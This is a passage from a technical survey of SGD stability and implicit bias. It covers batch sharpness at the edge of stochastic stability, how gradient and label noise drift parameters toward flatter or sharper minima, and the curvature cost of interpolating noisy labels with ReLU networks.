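The same limit follows from one of Mulayoff and Michaeli's simpler necessary conditions. With a batch size of one, that condition is $\eta\le2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)\big/\frac1n\sum_i\|H_i\|_F^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. At an exact fit with a single output, $H_i$ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so $\|H_i\|_F$ equals $\mathrm{Tr}(H_i)$. The mean of the squared traces is at least the square of their mean, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)^2$, so $\eta\le2/\mathrm{Tr}(H)$. For larger batches, the same argument gives only $\mathrm{Tr}(H)\le2/(p\eta)$, or about $2B/\eta$.

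An earlier result, by Wu, Zhang and Su (2022), in *When does SGD favor flat minima?*, limits the Frobenius norm for any batch size:

$$\|H\|_F\le\frac1\eta\sqrt{\frac{B}{\mu_0}} .$$

The bound requires an assumption about the noise in the gradient. Let $S$ be the covariance of the single-example gradients and $G$ the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian $H$. The alignment $\mathrm{Tr}(SG)/(2\mathcal L\|G\|_F^2)$ is large when the noise is strong relative to the loss and points mainly in directions of high curvature. The assumption is that this alignment is at least $\mu_0$ near the minimum. The noise in each step then multiplies the expected loss by at least $\eta^2\mu_0\|H\|_F^2/B$, so the loss grows exponentially if this factor exceeds 1. In small experiments, SGD left a sharp minimum in about ten steps.

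The alignment assumption has been proved for linear networks with unlimited Gaussian data and for some models in which only the last layer is trained. For other networks, the evidence is experimental. Wu and colleagues measured alignment values of about 0.01 when classifying all ten CIFAR-10 classes and about 0.1 for two classes, and these values depended little on network size. The Frobenius norms measured on CIFAR-10 were close to the bound.

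Which limit is tighter depends on the batch size $B$. With $B=1$ and $\mu_0=0.01$, the Frobenius limit allows a Frobenius norm of up to $10/\eta$. The trace limit allows at most $2/\eta$, because the Frobenius norm is never larger than the trace. But the trace limit grows in proportion to $B$, while the Frobenius limit grows only in proportion to $\sqrt B$. For this value of $\mu_0$, the two limits are equal at a batch size of about 25, and the Frobenius limit is tighter for larger batches.

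Neither limit depends on the number of parameters. Summing Ma and Ying's bounds over all $D$ parameters gives a trace limit of $2D/\eta$, which is too weak to restrict a large network. Wu and Su also extend the Frobenius bound to low-loss regions that training passes through without converging, again assuming alignment.

### What settles at $2/\eta$ during SGD training

Under SGD the sharpness usually levels off below $2/\eta$, at a height that depends on the batch size. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that settles at $2/\eta$ for every batch size they tested. They call it batch sharpness:

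$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[g_B^\top H_B\,g_B\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\|g_B\|^2\big]},$$

where $g_B$ and $H_B$ are the gradient and Hessian on a random batch. It measures the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. To second order, a step changes the loss on the batch that produced it by $-\eta\|g_B\|^2+\tfrac12\eta^2g_B^\top H_Bg_B$. When the batch sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, an average step therefore raises the loss on the very examples it was meant to improve.

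In fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, batch sharpness rose to $2/\eta$ and then stayed near it. Andreyev and Beneventano call this regime the edge of stochastic stability. The ordinary sharpness stopped rising at the same time, at a lower level. Changes made during training suggest that batch sharpness, rather than ordinary sharpness, governs stability. Raising the step size or reducing the batch size caused a sudden spike in the loss, even though the ordinary sharpness was below both the old and the new values of $2/\eta$. The batch sharpness then returned to $2/\eta$, and the ordinary sharpness ended lower than before.

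Random noise alone does not reproduce the effect. When Andreyev and Beneventano added Gaussian noise to the full-batch gradient, the sharpness still rose to $2/\eta$, as in ordinary gradient descent. It levelled off lower only when the noise randomly reweighted the examples, which changes the Hessian as well as the gradient from step to step.

Batch sharpness does not always give the exact stability limit at a minimum. With curvatures 0 and 2, it is 2 near the minimum, which gives the correct step-size threshold of 1. With curvatures 1 and 3, it is $(1^3+3^3)/(1^2+3^2)=2.8$, which gives a threshold of 0.71 instead of the exact 0.8. The claim that batch sharpness settles at $2/\eta$ therefore rests on observations of how networks train, and the experiments cover only image classification, mostly with squared loss and without momentum or Adam. There is no formula yet for the level at which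 the ordinary sharpness settles. Its gap below $2/\eta$ did not follow a power law in the batch size, and the level also depended on the step sizes used earlier in the run.

### Where the linear approximation stops being informative

If the linearised update is unstable at a minimum, SGD will not normally converge there, but the analysis does not show where it will go instead. As the parameters move away from the minimum, the quadratic approximation fails, and they may drift to a flatter fit, settle into a cycle or, as Ma and Ying note, keep oscillating around the same minimum at a greater distance. Mulayoff and Michaeli left open whether SGD has a self-stabilising mechanism like that of gradient descent. Andreyev and Beneventano observed spikes and recoveries that suggest it does, but they do not have a full theory of the mechanism.

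Training may not reach a minimum even if that minimum is stable. A small step size makes both sharp and flat minima stable, and in the experiments of Wu, Ma and E, gradient descent ended at sharp ones. Progressive sharpening happens far from any minimum, so an analysis of the region around a minimum cannot predict it.

The mean-square criterion can also be too strict for a typical run. With curvatures 1 and 3 and $\eta=0.9$, each single-example step multiplies the displacement by $0.1$ or $-1.7$. The mean square grows by a factor of 1.45 per step because of rare runs in which SGD draws the second example many times in a row. In a typical run the two factors occur about equally often, so the displacement shrinks to about 0.17 times its size every two steps. Some theories therefore define stability by what happens with high probability. They predict that SGD can converge at step sizes well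 beyond the full-batch limit, but Mulayoff and Michaeli point out that extensive experiments have not shown this.

Linearisation cannot determine whether a minimum is stable when the Hessian is zero. For $f=ab$ with label 0, the loss near the origin is $\tfrac12a^2b^2$, so the Hessian at the origin is zero and the linearised update leaves every displacement unchanged at any step size. With cross-entropy, there is no finite exact fit to linearise around. Dexter and colleagues note that label smoothing makes their theory meaningful again, because it gives the wrong classes a small target probability and so keeps the best outputs finite.

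At a non-interpolating minimum, the quadratic approximation can fail even below the threshold. The examples' gradients keep pushing the parameters away from the minimum, and a stable linearised update guarantees only that the resulting spread is finite. If the spread is wider than the region where the loss is nearly quadratic, the Hessian at the minimum no longer describes the loss across the whole spread.

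## What gradient noise does at each kind of minimum

Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on a random batch and the gradient on the full training set. At an interpolating minimum it is zero, so SGD can stop there. At a non-interpolating minimum it persists, so SGD keeps moving and the training loss stays above its lowest value. This motion can also carry the parameters slowly along the valley floor to minima that are usually flatter but can be sharper.

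### Noise that fades and noise that persists

At a minimum the full gradient is zero, so a batch's gradient consists entirely of noise. For batches of $B$ examples out of $n$, drawn without repeats, the noise has covariance

$$p\,\Sigma_g,\qquad \Sigma_g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,g_i^\top,$$

where $p$ is the number from the stability threshold, close to $1/B$ for a large data set. The covariance is zero only if every $g_i$ is zero or the batch is the whole data set.

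Near an interpolating minimum, the gradient noise shrinks in proportion to the distance from the minimum, because example $i$ has a gradient of about $H_i\delta$ at displacement $\delta$. Below the stability threshold, SGD therefore converges in the curved directions without any reduction in step size. If the average Hessian has no curvature along a direction $v$, then no $H_i$ has any either, because none has negative curvature to offset another's positive curvature. Mulayoff and Michaeli conclude that the linearised updates leave the flat part of the displacement exactly at its starting value, whichever batches SGD draws.

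In the one-parameter model with both labels equal to 1, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta$. At $\eta=0.1$, a hundred steps reduce the distance to about 0.003% of its starting value. With labels $1$ and $-1$, the distance keeps fluctuating.

### The spread around a regular minimum

With labels $1$ and $-1$ and one example per batch, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_t\pm\eta,$$

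where the sign is random. The average of $\theta$ tends to zero. In the long run its variance $V$ must satisfy $V=(1-\eta)^2V+\eta^2$, which gives

$$V=\frac{\eta}{2-\eta}.$$

The variance is about 0.053 at $\eta=0.1$ and 0.005 at $\eta=0.01$, so the typical distance from the minimum falls from 0.23 to 0.07. At $\eta=1$ every step lands exactly on the label just drawn, and the variance is 1. The variance grows without limit as $\eta$ approaches the stability threshold of 2.

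The training loss in this model is $\tfrac12\theta^2+\tfrac12$, so it averages 0.526 at the larger step size and 0.503 at the smaller one, although the minimum is the same. Mulayoff and Michaeli use this effect to explain the common drop in loss soon after the step size is cut. In this model, half of the excess disappears within about 35 steps of the cut. With both labels at 1, the loss falls to zero at either step size. A smaller step size also damps the oscillation at the edge of stability, so a drop does not prove that a network is near a non-interpolating minimum.

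For regular minima in general, Mulayoff and Michaeli derive the limiting covariance $\Sigma_\infty$ in the curved directions:

$$\mathrm{vec}(\Sigma_\infty)=\eta p\,(2C-\eta D)^\dagger\,\mathrm{vec}(\Sigma_g),$$

where $C$ and $D$ are the matrices from the exact stability threshold, vec writes a matrix as one long vector, and only the part of $\Sigma_g$ in the curved directions counts. For one parameter whose curvatures have mean $a$ and standard deviation $s$, this becomes

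$$V=\frac{\eta p\,\overline{g^2}}{2a-\eta\,(a^2+ps^2)},$$

where $\overline{g^2}$ is the mean squared gradient of the examples. The denominator reaches zero exactly at the stability threshold. For small steps and a large data set, $V\approx\eta\,\overline{g^2}/(2aB)$, so halving the step size reduces the spread as much as doubling the batch.

The flat directions have no restoring force. If individual examples' gradients have components along these directions, SGD performs a random walk whose mean squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose two examples have losses $\tfrac12u^2+v$ and $\tfrac12u^2-v$. Their average, $\tfrac12u^2$, is flat in $v$, but every single-example step moves $v$ up or down by $\eta$. After 10,000 steps at $\eta=0.01$, $v$ has typically moved by about 1. As Mulayoff and Michaeli point out, moving along a flat direction leaves the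 training loss unchanged but may change the model.

With squared loss, the random walk cannot happen if the outputs are linear in the parameters. Moving along a flat direction then leaves every training output unchanged, so the gradients $r_i\nabla f_i$ have no component along it. Since regular minima that do not interpolate arise mainly in such models, the random walk probably causes movement along a valley less often than the theorem might suggest. In the model $f=ab$, the movement has another cause.

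### How persistent noise flattens a minimum

Let $r=ab-y$ be the residual on the example that SGD draws. The update replaces $a$ with $a-\eta rb$ and $b$ with $b-\eta ra$. It therefore multiplies $a+b$ by $1-\eta r$ and $a-b$ by $1+\eta r$, and so multiplies their product, $a^2-b^2$, by

$$1-\eta^2r^2 .$$

This is the same factor as for full-batch descent, but with the residual of the sampled example. The nearby minimum becomes less sharp as the imbalance $a^2-b^2$ shrinks.

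Suppose training has reached $(2,\,0.5)$, where the sharpness is 4.25. If the only label is 1, the residual is zero, so the parameters stop changing.

If the same input instead occurs twice, with labels 0 and 2, full-batch descent still stays at $(2,\,0.5)$ because the average residual is zero. But with one example per batch, SGD has a residual of about $+1$ or $-1$ at every step. At $\eta=0.1$, the imbalance shrinks by about 1% per step, whichever label SGD draws. At that rate, it would fall from 3.75 to about 1.4 after 100 steps and 0.5 after 200, while the sharpness would fall from 4.25 to 2.4 and then 2.06, approaching the minimum of 2. The actual decline is somewhat faster because $ab$ fluctuates around 1, which makes the average squared residual larger than 1.

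Mulayoff and Michaeli's covariance theorem does not cover this case because the minimum is not regular. Their linearised updates would also not reproduce the drift, since on average they follow gradient descent on a quadratic loss. The drift occurs because the curvature changes along the valley, and describing that change requires third derivatives.

It is also slow, taking about 70 steps to halve the imbalance at $\eta=0.1$ and 6,900 at $\eta=0.01$. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) gives general time scales for SGD and Adam of about $1/\eta$ steps to reach the valley floor and about $1/\eta^2$ to move a substantial distance along it, up to logarithmic factors. Cutting the step size tenfold lowers the loss quickly but makes the flattening about a hundred times slower.

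### Training with freshly drawn label noise

The run with labels 0 and 2 is identical to a run with a single example of label 1, where the algorithm adds noise of $+1$ or $-1$ to the label at each step. The second method is known as label-noise SGD. A large network can memorise a fixed wrong label, which makes the residual zero, but it cannot memorise noise that changes at every step. With this noise, the exact fits are no longer what *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls absorbing states, which a random process cannot leave.

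Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extend the calculation to general models with one output. For label noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, they show that SGD near an exact fit behaves like gradient descent on a penalised loss:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)+\rho R(\theta),\qquad \rho=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B},\qquad R=-\frac1{2\eta}\sum_i\log\!\Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda_i}2\Big)=\sum_i\Big(\frac{\lambda_i}4+\frac{\eta\lambda_i^2}{16}+\dots\Big),$$

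where the $\lambda_i$ are the Hessian's eigenvalues. The penalty comes from the fluctuation across the valley, whose variance in a direction with curvature $\lambda_i$ is $\rho/(2-\eta\lambda_i)$. With $\lambda_i=\sigma=B=1$ this is the $\eta/(2-\eta)$ of the one-parameter model. When $\eta$ is small, the variance is about $\rho/2$ in every curved direction, so the fluctuation raises the average loss by about $\tfrac{\rho}4$ times the trace. The average loss is therefore higher where the valley is narrower, and the parameters drift away from such places.

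For small steps, the penalty $R$ is about a quarter of the trace. As the sharpness approaches $2/\eta$, the top eigenvalue's logarithmic term grows without bound and dominates $R$. At $\eta=0.1$, an eigenvalue of 1 contributes 0.26, close to a quarter of its value, but an eigenvalue of 19 contributes 15, about three times as much as a quarter of its value.

Damian and colleagues prove that a run starting near an exact fit comes close to an approximate stationary point of $\mathcal L/\rho+R$ within a polynomial number of steps. They divide by $\rho$ because every exact fit would otherwise count as approximately stationary when $\rho$ is small. A stationary point need not be the flattest exact fit. The proof also requires smooth outputs and a step size that is a fixed margin below the stability limit.

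They also tested whether label noise can move a network away from weights that generalise poorly. They started ResNet18, a standard image classifier, from two sets of weights that classified all the CIFAR-10 training images correctly. The first came from full-batch descent and had 76% test accuracy, and the second came from a network that had first memorised random labels and had 48%. Training with a 20% chance of flipping each label lowered the trace in both cases. From the first set, test accuracy rose to match that of ordinary SGD, and from the second it came within 1%. The experiment used cross-entropy, so the starting points were not strictly exact fits, and the accuracy could have improved for reasons other than the lower trace.

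Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, follow the drift for longer, over the full $1/\eta^2$ steps, in the limit of small $\eta$. With label noise, the noise covariance at an exact fit is $\sigma^2H$, which has no component along the surface of exact fits. The random motion along the surface therefore disappears in the limit, leaving a smooth descent:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\tau}=-\frac{\sigma^2}4\,\nabla_{\!\parallel}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

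where $\nabla_{\!\parallel}$ is the gradient along the surface and one unit of the time $\tau$ is $1/\eta^2$ single-example steps. For $f=ab$ with $\sigma=1$, this equation makes $a^2-b^2$ decay at rate 1 in $\tau$, or $\eta^2$ per step, which agrees with the exact factor $1-\eta^2r^2$.

Li and colleagues apply the result to a model whose output is $\sum_j x_j(u_j^2-v_j^2)$, a linear function with coefficients $w_j=u_j^2-v_j^2$. If the inputs are all $\pm1$, the trace at an exact fit is $4\sum_j(u_j^2+v_j^2)$. For given coefficients, the smallest possible trace is $4\sum_j|w_j|$, so the flattest interpolator also has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Minimising that sum is a standard way to recover a function in which most coefficients are zero. Li and colleagues prove that label-noise SGD with a small enough step size recovers such a function from almost any starting point. If $k$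 of the $d$ coefficients are nonzero, label-noise SGD needs on the order of $k\log d$ examples, while gradient descent from very large initial weights needs on the order of $d$.

### A matrix-factorisation experiment

*The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues, 2023) compared SGD with and without label noise on data that the model could fit exactly. The task was to recover a $60\times60$ matrix of rank 3 from 600 random linear measurements of its 3,600 entries. The model was a product of 2, 3, 5 or 10 weight matrices. Both versions reached a very low training loss, but most of the many exact fits are far from the true matrix.

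With label noise, the trace of the Hessian fell gradually and then levelled off. The nuclear norm of the product matrix (the sum of its singular values) fell with it and reached the lowest value possible for an exact fit, which Gatmiry and colleagues had computed separately by convex optimisation. The test loss also fell sharply and ended much lower than it did under SGD without label noise.

Their theory explains why the trace and the nuclear norm fell together. If the measurements approximately preserve the size of every rank-one matrix, the lowest trace among factorisations of a matrix $M$ into $L$ layers is nearly proportional to

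$$L\,\|M\|_*^{\,2-2/L},$$

where $\|M\|_*$ is the nuclear norm. For a single number $w$ in place of $M$, this is the lower limit $L\,w^{2-2/L}$ found earlier for deep linear networks. The flattest interpolator is therefore also, approximately, the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, which favours matrices of low rank.

In the runs without label noise, the training loss occasionally spiked even after falling to about $10^{-12}$, and after each recovery the trace, the nuclear norm and the test loss were lower. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that these minima may have been too sharp for SGD to be stable there, but note that instability alone does not explain why the next minimum was flatter. The self-stabilisation described earlier for full-batch descent would produce this pattern, but that this happened here is a conjecture. So plain SGD can still move from a nearly exact fit to a flatter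 one if the first is unstable, while label noise flattens stable fits too.

### When noise leads to sharper minima

The drift towards a low trace depends on the shape of the noise. Li and colleagues show that noise of equal strength in every direction lowers the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero eigenvalues instead, while the parameters move randomly along the surface. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which ordinary mini-batch SGD cycles forever, so no fixed penalty can describe its path.

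In February 2026, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argued that SGD has no preference for flatness as such. They start from an earlier result that, for small step sizes, SGD approximately minimises

$$\mathcal L(\theta)+\frac\eta4\,\mathbb E\,\|g_B\|^2,$$

where $g_B$ is the gradient on a random batch. Among minima with the same training loss, SGD should therefore favour those with the smallest gradient fluctuation, $\mathbb E\|g_B\|^2$. At an interpolating minimum the fluctuation is zero, so this principle does not distinguish between exact fits unless the algorithm adds fresh noise.

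If a model has one output and its residuals are pure label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the fluctuation is proportional to $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$. Minimising the fluctuation then means minimising the trace, which agrees with the label-noise theories. Xu and colleagues note that those theories had all considered a single output. With several outputs, the trace counts the squared gradients of all outputs equally, but the fluctuation weights them by each output's noise variance, so large gradients matter less in outputs with less noise.

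A two-layer linear network with two inputs and two outputs makes the difference concrete. Suppose that it has to copy its inputs, which are independent with variance 1. The first layer multiplies input $k$ by $1/c_k$ and the second multiplies the result by $c_k$, so every choice of $c_1$ and $c_2$ gives the same function. If the labels have independent noise with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, then for single-example batches

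$$\mathrm{Tr}(H)=2\sum_{k=1}^2\Big(c_k^2+\frac1{c_k^2}\Big),\qquad \mathbb E\|g_B\|^2=\sum_{k=1}^2\Big(2\sigma_k^2c_k^2+\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{c_k^2}\Big).$$

The trace is lowest at $c_1=c_2=1$, where it equals 8. If $\sigma_1=\sigma_2$, the fluctuation is lowest there too. But if $\sigma_1=1$ and $\sigma_2=0.1$, the fluctuation there is 4.04, and its minimum is 3.13, at $c_1^2\approx0.71$ and $c_2^2\approx7.1$, where the trace is 18.7. A large $c_2$ adds little noise to the first layer's gradients because the second output has little noise. It also shrinks the hidden value that carries the second input, which reduces the noise in the second layer's gradients. With $\sigma_2=0.01$, the trace at the point of least fluctuation rises to 146, although there are still minima with a trace of 8.

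Xu and colleagues solve the problem for linear networks of any depth $L$. All solutions with the least fluctuation have the same Hessian eigenvalues, so the final curvature does not depend on where training starts. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance across output directions, the Hessian trace lies between constant multiples of $L\sqrt\kappa$ and $L\kappa$, under mild conditions on the data. The trace is the lowest possible only when the noise is equal in all directions. The top eigenvalue has similar bounds when the principal directions of the noise, the inputs and the target function are aligned.

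If the data fix the final curvature, curvature must rise in a run that starts in a flatter region and fall in one that starts in a sharper region. The direction of change in a plot of curvature during training is therefore not enough to show whether training favours flatness or sharpness.

### Tests of the fluctuation theory

Xu and colleagues first trained three-layer linear networks with two outputs. When the label noise had a standard deviation of 10 on both outputs, the trace converged to the predicted minimum. When the standard deviation was 10 on one output and 0.1 on the other, the trace kept rising well above that minimum. In a separate run with unequal noise, they switched from SGD to full-batch descent partway through, and the rise stopped. This supports gradient noise as the cause, since ordinary progressive sharpening also occurs with full batches.

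They found the same pattern in small nonlinear networks:

| Network | Noise levels, unequal case | Noise levels, equal case |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer ReLU network, two outputs | 3 and 0.03 | 3 and 3 |
| Small transformer, eight outputs | 4 for one, 0.04 for the rest | 4 for all |
| Two-layer ReLU network on MNIST | 10 for five classes, 1 for five | 10 for all |

In each case the network ended with a higher trace when the noise was unequal. In the first two rows, a student network with 4 hidden units was trained to imitate a teacher with 100, using squared loss and fresh random inputs, so it could not fit its labels exactly. The MNIST network used cross-entropy. In further tests, which included recurrent networks, the trace generally rose as the noise became more unequal, but levelled off when the inequality was extreme. Xu and colleagues attribute the plateau to limited training time.

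The unequal cases also had less total noise, which could weaken any drift towards flat minima. In the linear theory, the total does not affect the final curvature, because scaling all the noise variances equally leaves the solution unchanged. The nonlinear experiments do not separate the effect of unequal noise from that of lower total noise as cleanly.

The theory keeps only the leading effect of a small step size, and it describes where SGD should end but not the path it takes. Xu and colleagues say it cannot explain the edge of stability, and that very large steps might suppress SGD's tendency towards sharper minima. They suggest it could help explain why transformers become sharper when they learn to predict text, since common words such as "the" are much more predictable than nouns and verbs, so the noise is very unequal. They trained their own transformer on random numbers, so this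 explanation remains untested on language.

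## The curvature cost of fitting noisy labels exactly

In the one-parameter and deep linear models, sharpness alone is not enough to tell whether a network has fitted its data. But when the labels contain random noise, a two-layer ReLU network with one input variable has to zigzag to pass through every label, so its sharpness grows at least in proportion to the square of the number of examples. A minimum that leaves the noise unfitted can stay flat. With many input variables, this difference can disappear, depending on where the data points lie.

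### Flat fits have smaller changes of slope

The output of a two-layer ReLU network with one input is a chain of straight pieces joined at points called knots. Each hidden neuron switches on or off at one knot and changes the slope there. The total variation of the slope is the sum of the sizes of these changes. It is 0 for a straight line and 4 for a tent that rises with slope 2 and falls with slope $-2$.

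Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, prove that an exact fit can be stable at step size $\eta$ only if

$$V(f)=\sum_j|\Delta_j|\,g(\tau_j)\;\le\;\frac1\eta-\frac12,$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the change of slope at the knot $\tau_j$ and $g$ is a weight that depends on the training inputs. Larger steps therefore allow only smoother functions. The weight is the smaller of two numbers, one for each side of the knot. The number for the right side is

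$$P(X>\tau)^2\cdot\mathbb E[X-\tau\mid X>\tau]\cdot\sqrt{1+\mathbb E[X\mid X>\tau]^2},$$

where $X$ is a training input picked at random. It is small if few inputs lie to the right of the knot, or if they lie close to it.

For inputs spread evenly over $[-1,1]$, the weight is about 0.14 at the centre, 0.02 at 0.5 and 0.00017 at 0.9. With $\eta=0.1$, the limit on $V(f)$ is 9.5, so a stable exact fit can change slope by at most 68 at the centre but by up to 55,000 at 0.9. The weight is zero beyond the outermost inputs, so stability does not restrict the function there.

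The bound follows from the tangent kernel. At an exact fit, the sharpness is at least the squared length of the average output gradient. (To see this, apply $K/n$ to the vector whose entries are all equal.) The trainable constant in the output contributes 1 to that squared length. Now take a neuron with input weight $w>0$ and output weight $v$, active on a fraction $p$ of the inputs, whose mean is $m$. It contributes

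$$p^2w^2(m-\tau)^2+p^2v^2(1+m^2)\;\ge\;2\,|wv|\,p^2(m-\tau)\sqrt{1+m^2}.$$

The inequality holds because $A^2+B^2\ge2AB$. Since $|wv|$ is the neuron's change of slope, summing over the neurons gives

$$\text{sharpness}\;\ge\;1+2V(f),$$

and the stability limit of $2/\eta$ then gives the theorem. The limit is necessary for SGD too, so the theorem covers every batch size.

Rescaling the layers changes $w$ and $v$ but not their product, so the bound applies to every set of weights that computes $f$, including the flattest. It therefore avoids the objection of Dinh and colleagues that rescaling can make any minimum sharp. Stability here restricts the function itself, whereas in deep linear networks it only selects among weights that compute the same function.

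In experiments, Mulayoff and colleagues trained a network from one starting point with several step sizes $\eta$. Each run ended with sharpness at $2/\eta$, and larger steps gave smoother functions. At large step sizes, $1+2V(f)$ was close to the measured sharpness, so the bound was nearly tight. The smoothest function was flat in the middle of the data but bent strongly outside the data range, where the weight in $V(f)$ is zero.

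The theorem assumes that no knot coincides with a training input, because the loss has no Hessian when one does. Very smooth exact fits tend to have knots at training inputs. A second theorem covers these fits, with a correction that is small only if the network has few surplus neurons per example.

### Extending the bound to inexact fits

Away from an exact fit, the residual part of the Hessian could cancel some of the curvature that a zigzag creates. Qiao and colleagues show that it cannot cancel much. If the inputs lie in $[-x_{\max},x_{\max}]$ with $x_{\max}\ge1$, then at any point where the loss is twice differentiable,

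$$V(f)\;\le\;\frac{\text{sharpness}}2-\frac12+x_{\max}\sqrt{2\mathcal L}.$$

The last term comes from a limit on the second derivatives of the output. In a two-layer ReLU network, the only nonzero second derivatives are those with respect to a neuron's output weight and the same neuron's input weight or bias. For an active neuron, these equal $x$ and 1 respectively. No direction in parameter space therefore has a second derivative above $2x_{\max}$, and the residual part is at most $2x_{\max}\sqrt{2\mathcal L}$. Extra neurons and larger weights do not raise this limit. In a deeper network, the second derivatives would contain the weights of other layers, so this argument would fail.

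With noise of standard deviation 1, the true function would have a training loss of $\tfrac12$. At that loss, and for inputs in $[-1,1]$, the residual part can shift the sharpness by at most 2, which is small compared with the curvature needed to fit such labels exactly.

### Why exact fits to noise are sharp

To isolate the effect of noise, Qiao and colleagues consider a true function that is zero everywhere. The inputs are equally spaced, and each label is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

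Any function that passes through two neighbouring points must, somewhere between them, have the slope of the straight line that joins them. For three neighbouring points a distance $h$ apart, the slope must therefore change by at least

$$\frac{|y_{j+2}-2y_{j+1}+y_j|}{h}.$$

The numerator is the absolute value of a mean-zero Gaussian variable with variance $6\sigma^2$, which averages about $1.95\sigma$. With $n$ points on $[-1,1]$, the spacing is about $2/n$, so the slope changes by about $\sigma n$ at each point. Summed over about $n$ points, the total change is about $\sigma n^2$. One factor of $n$ comes from the number of points, and the other from the spacing between them, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

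Changes near the edges have little weight, but a fixed share of them fall in the middle of the data. Qiao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every exact fit has sharpness of order at least $\sigma n^2$, however wide the network is. Their proof uses only some of the points and does not aim for a good constant. Averaging over the noise and using all the points gives a lower bound of about $0.07\,\sigma n^2$ when $n$ is large. For $\sigma=1$, this gives the following values.

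| Examples $n$ | Total change of slope, at least | Sharpness, at least | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,500 | 700 | 0.0029 |
| 200 | 38,500 | 2,800 | 0.0007 |
| 400 | 155,000 | 11,300 | 0.00018 |

Doubling the number of examples quadruples the sharpness that an exact fit needs and cuts the permitted step size to a quarter.

A non-interpolating minimum of the same loss can be far flatter. Suppose every hidden neuron is inactive on all the training inputs and the output constant equals the mean label. Only the constant affects the training outputs, so the Hessian has one eigenvalue of 1 and the rest are zero. The minimum is regular because each example's Hessian is the same. Its sharpness is 1 for every $n$, and its output is typically within about $\sigma/\sqrt n$ of the true function. With 100 examples and $\sigma=1$, an exact fit must be about 700 times as sharp,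 and it estimates that function less accurately.

A more complicated true function adds its own changes of slope, but their total does not grow with $n$. If the labels have no noise, more examples only divide the same bends into smaller steps. A network that reproduces half of the noise at every point has a loss above zero, but it still needs half the change of slope that an exact fit needs, and this also grows as $n^2$.

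Uneven spacing can require even steeper slopes. Among $n$ inputs drawn at random from an interval, the closest pair is typically a distance of order $1/n^2$ apart, so fitting both labels exactly can require a slope of order $\sigma n^2$.

### How well the flatter fits predict

Keeping the slope from changing too much also limits how much noise the network can fit. For noisy labels and squared loss, Qiao and colleagues prove that a stable solution has a mean squared error against the true function of at most

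$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)^{4/5}\left(\frac{x_{\max}}\eta+\sigma x_{\max}^2\right)^{2/5},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Ten times as many examples lower this bound by a factor of about 6.3. No method can achieve a better rate in $n$ over all functions with a given limit on the total variation of the slope, apart from the logarithmic factors.

The result has several conditions:

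- It measures the error at the training inputs, and only in an interior region where the weight $g$ stays above a fixed constant. For uniformly distributed inputs, this can be the middle two-thirds of the range.
- The true function must have a limited total change of slope, of order $1/\eta+\sigma x_{\max}$ at most. A step size that is too large therefore excludes good approximations to a strongly curved function.
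- The network's parameters must stay below a fixed bound, and the loss must be twice differentiable at the solution.
- In the interior region, the network must fit the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does. The theory does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach such a solution.

The last condition held in their simulations after a small number of steps. They trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on 30 equally spaced inputs in $[-0.5,0.5]$. The true function was a tent with slopes $2$ and $-2$, and the noise had standard deviation 0.5. With $\eta=0.4$, gradient descent found a function with few straight pieces, and most of its knots lay outside the data range. With $\eta=0.01$, the function had many more pieces and followed the noise.

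This agrees with the lower limit on sharpness. By the calculation used for the table, an exact fit to such data typically needs a sharpness of at least about 27. The stability limit $2/\eta$ is 5 at the larger step size, which rules out an exact fit, and 200 at the smaller one, which does not. As the step size increased between these two values, the error against the true function fell and then rose. The step size therefore acted like a smoothness penalty in ordinary statistics.

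### Neural shattering with many inputs

With $d$ inputs, each hidden neuron switches on at a flat boundary, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the slope bound to this case by replacing the change of slope with the size of the neuron's output weight times the length of its input-weight vector. For inputs uniform in a ball of radius 1, a boundary at distance $t$ from the centre has a weight in the bound of order $(1-t)^{d+2}$.

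At $t=0.9$, this weight is about $10^{-3}$ in one dimension and about $10^{-12}$ in ten. The share of inputs farther than 0.9 from the centre, where the weight is tiny, also rises from 10% to 65%. A neuron with its boundary near the surface is active on so few examples that it can have very large weights and still add almost nothing to the sharpness. A high-dimensional ball has room for exponentially many such neurons, each covering a different small cap. Liang and colleagues call this pattern neural shattering.

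They prove that, for stable solutions, the gap between the training loss and the expected loss on new data still shrinks at a rate of at least $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ the number of inputs, but that no rate better than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ is possible in the worst case. With ten inputs, halving the gap takes about four million times as many examples at the first rate and at least about 45 times as many at the second. Solutions with small weights, which weight decay favours, have a known rate of $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension, so halving the gap takes 16 times as many examples. The worst-case rate for stable solutions is slower than this when there are more than seven inputs.

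Even with one input, the mean squared error converges more slowly when the edges of the data are included. The rate is $n^{-4/5}$ in the interior, but over the whole range of the data the rates lie between $n^{-1/2}$ and $n^{-4/11}$.

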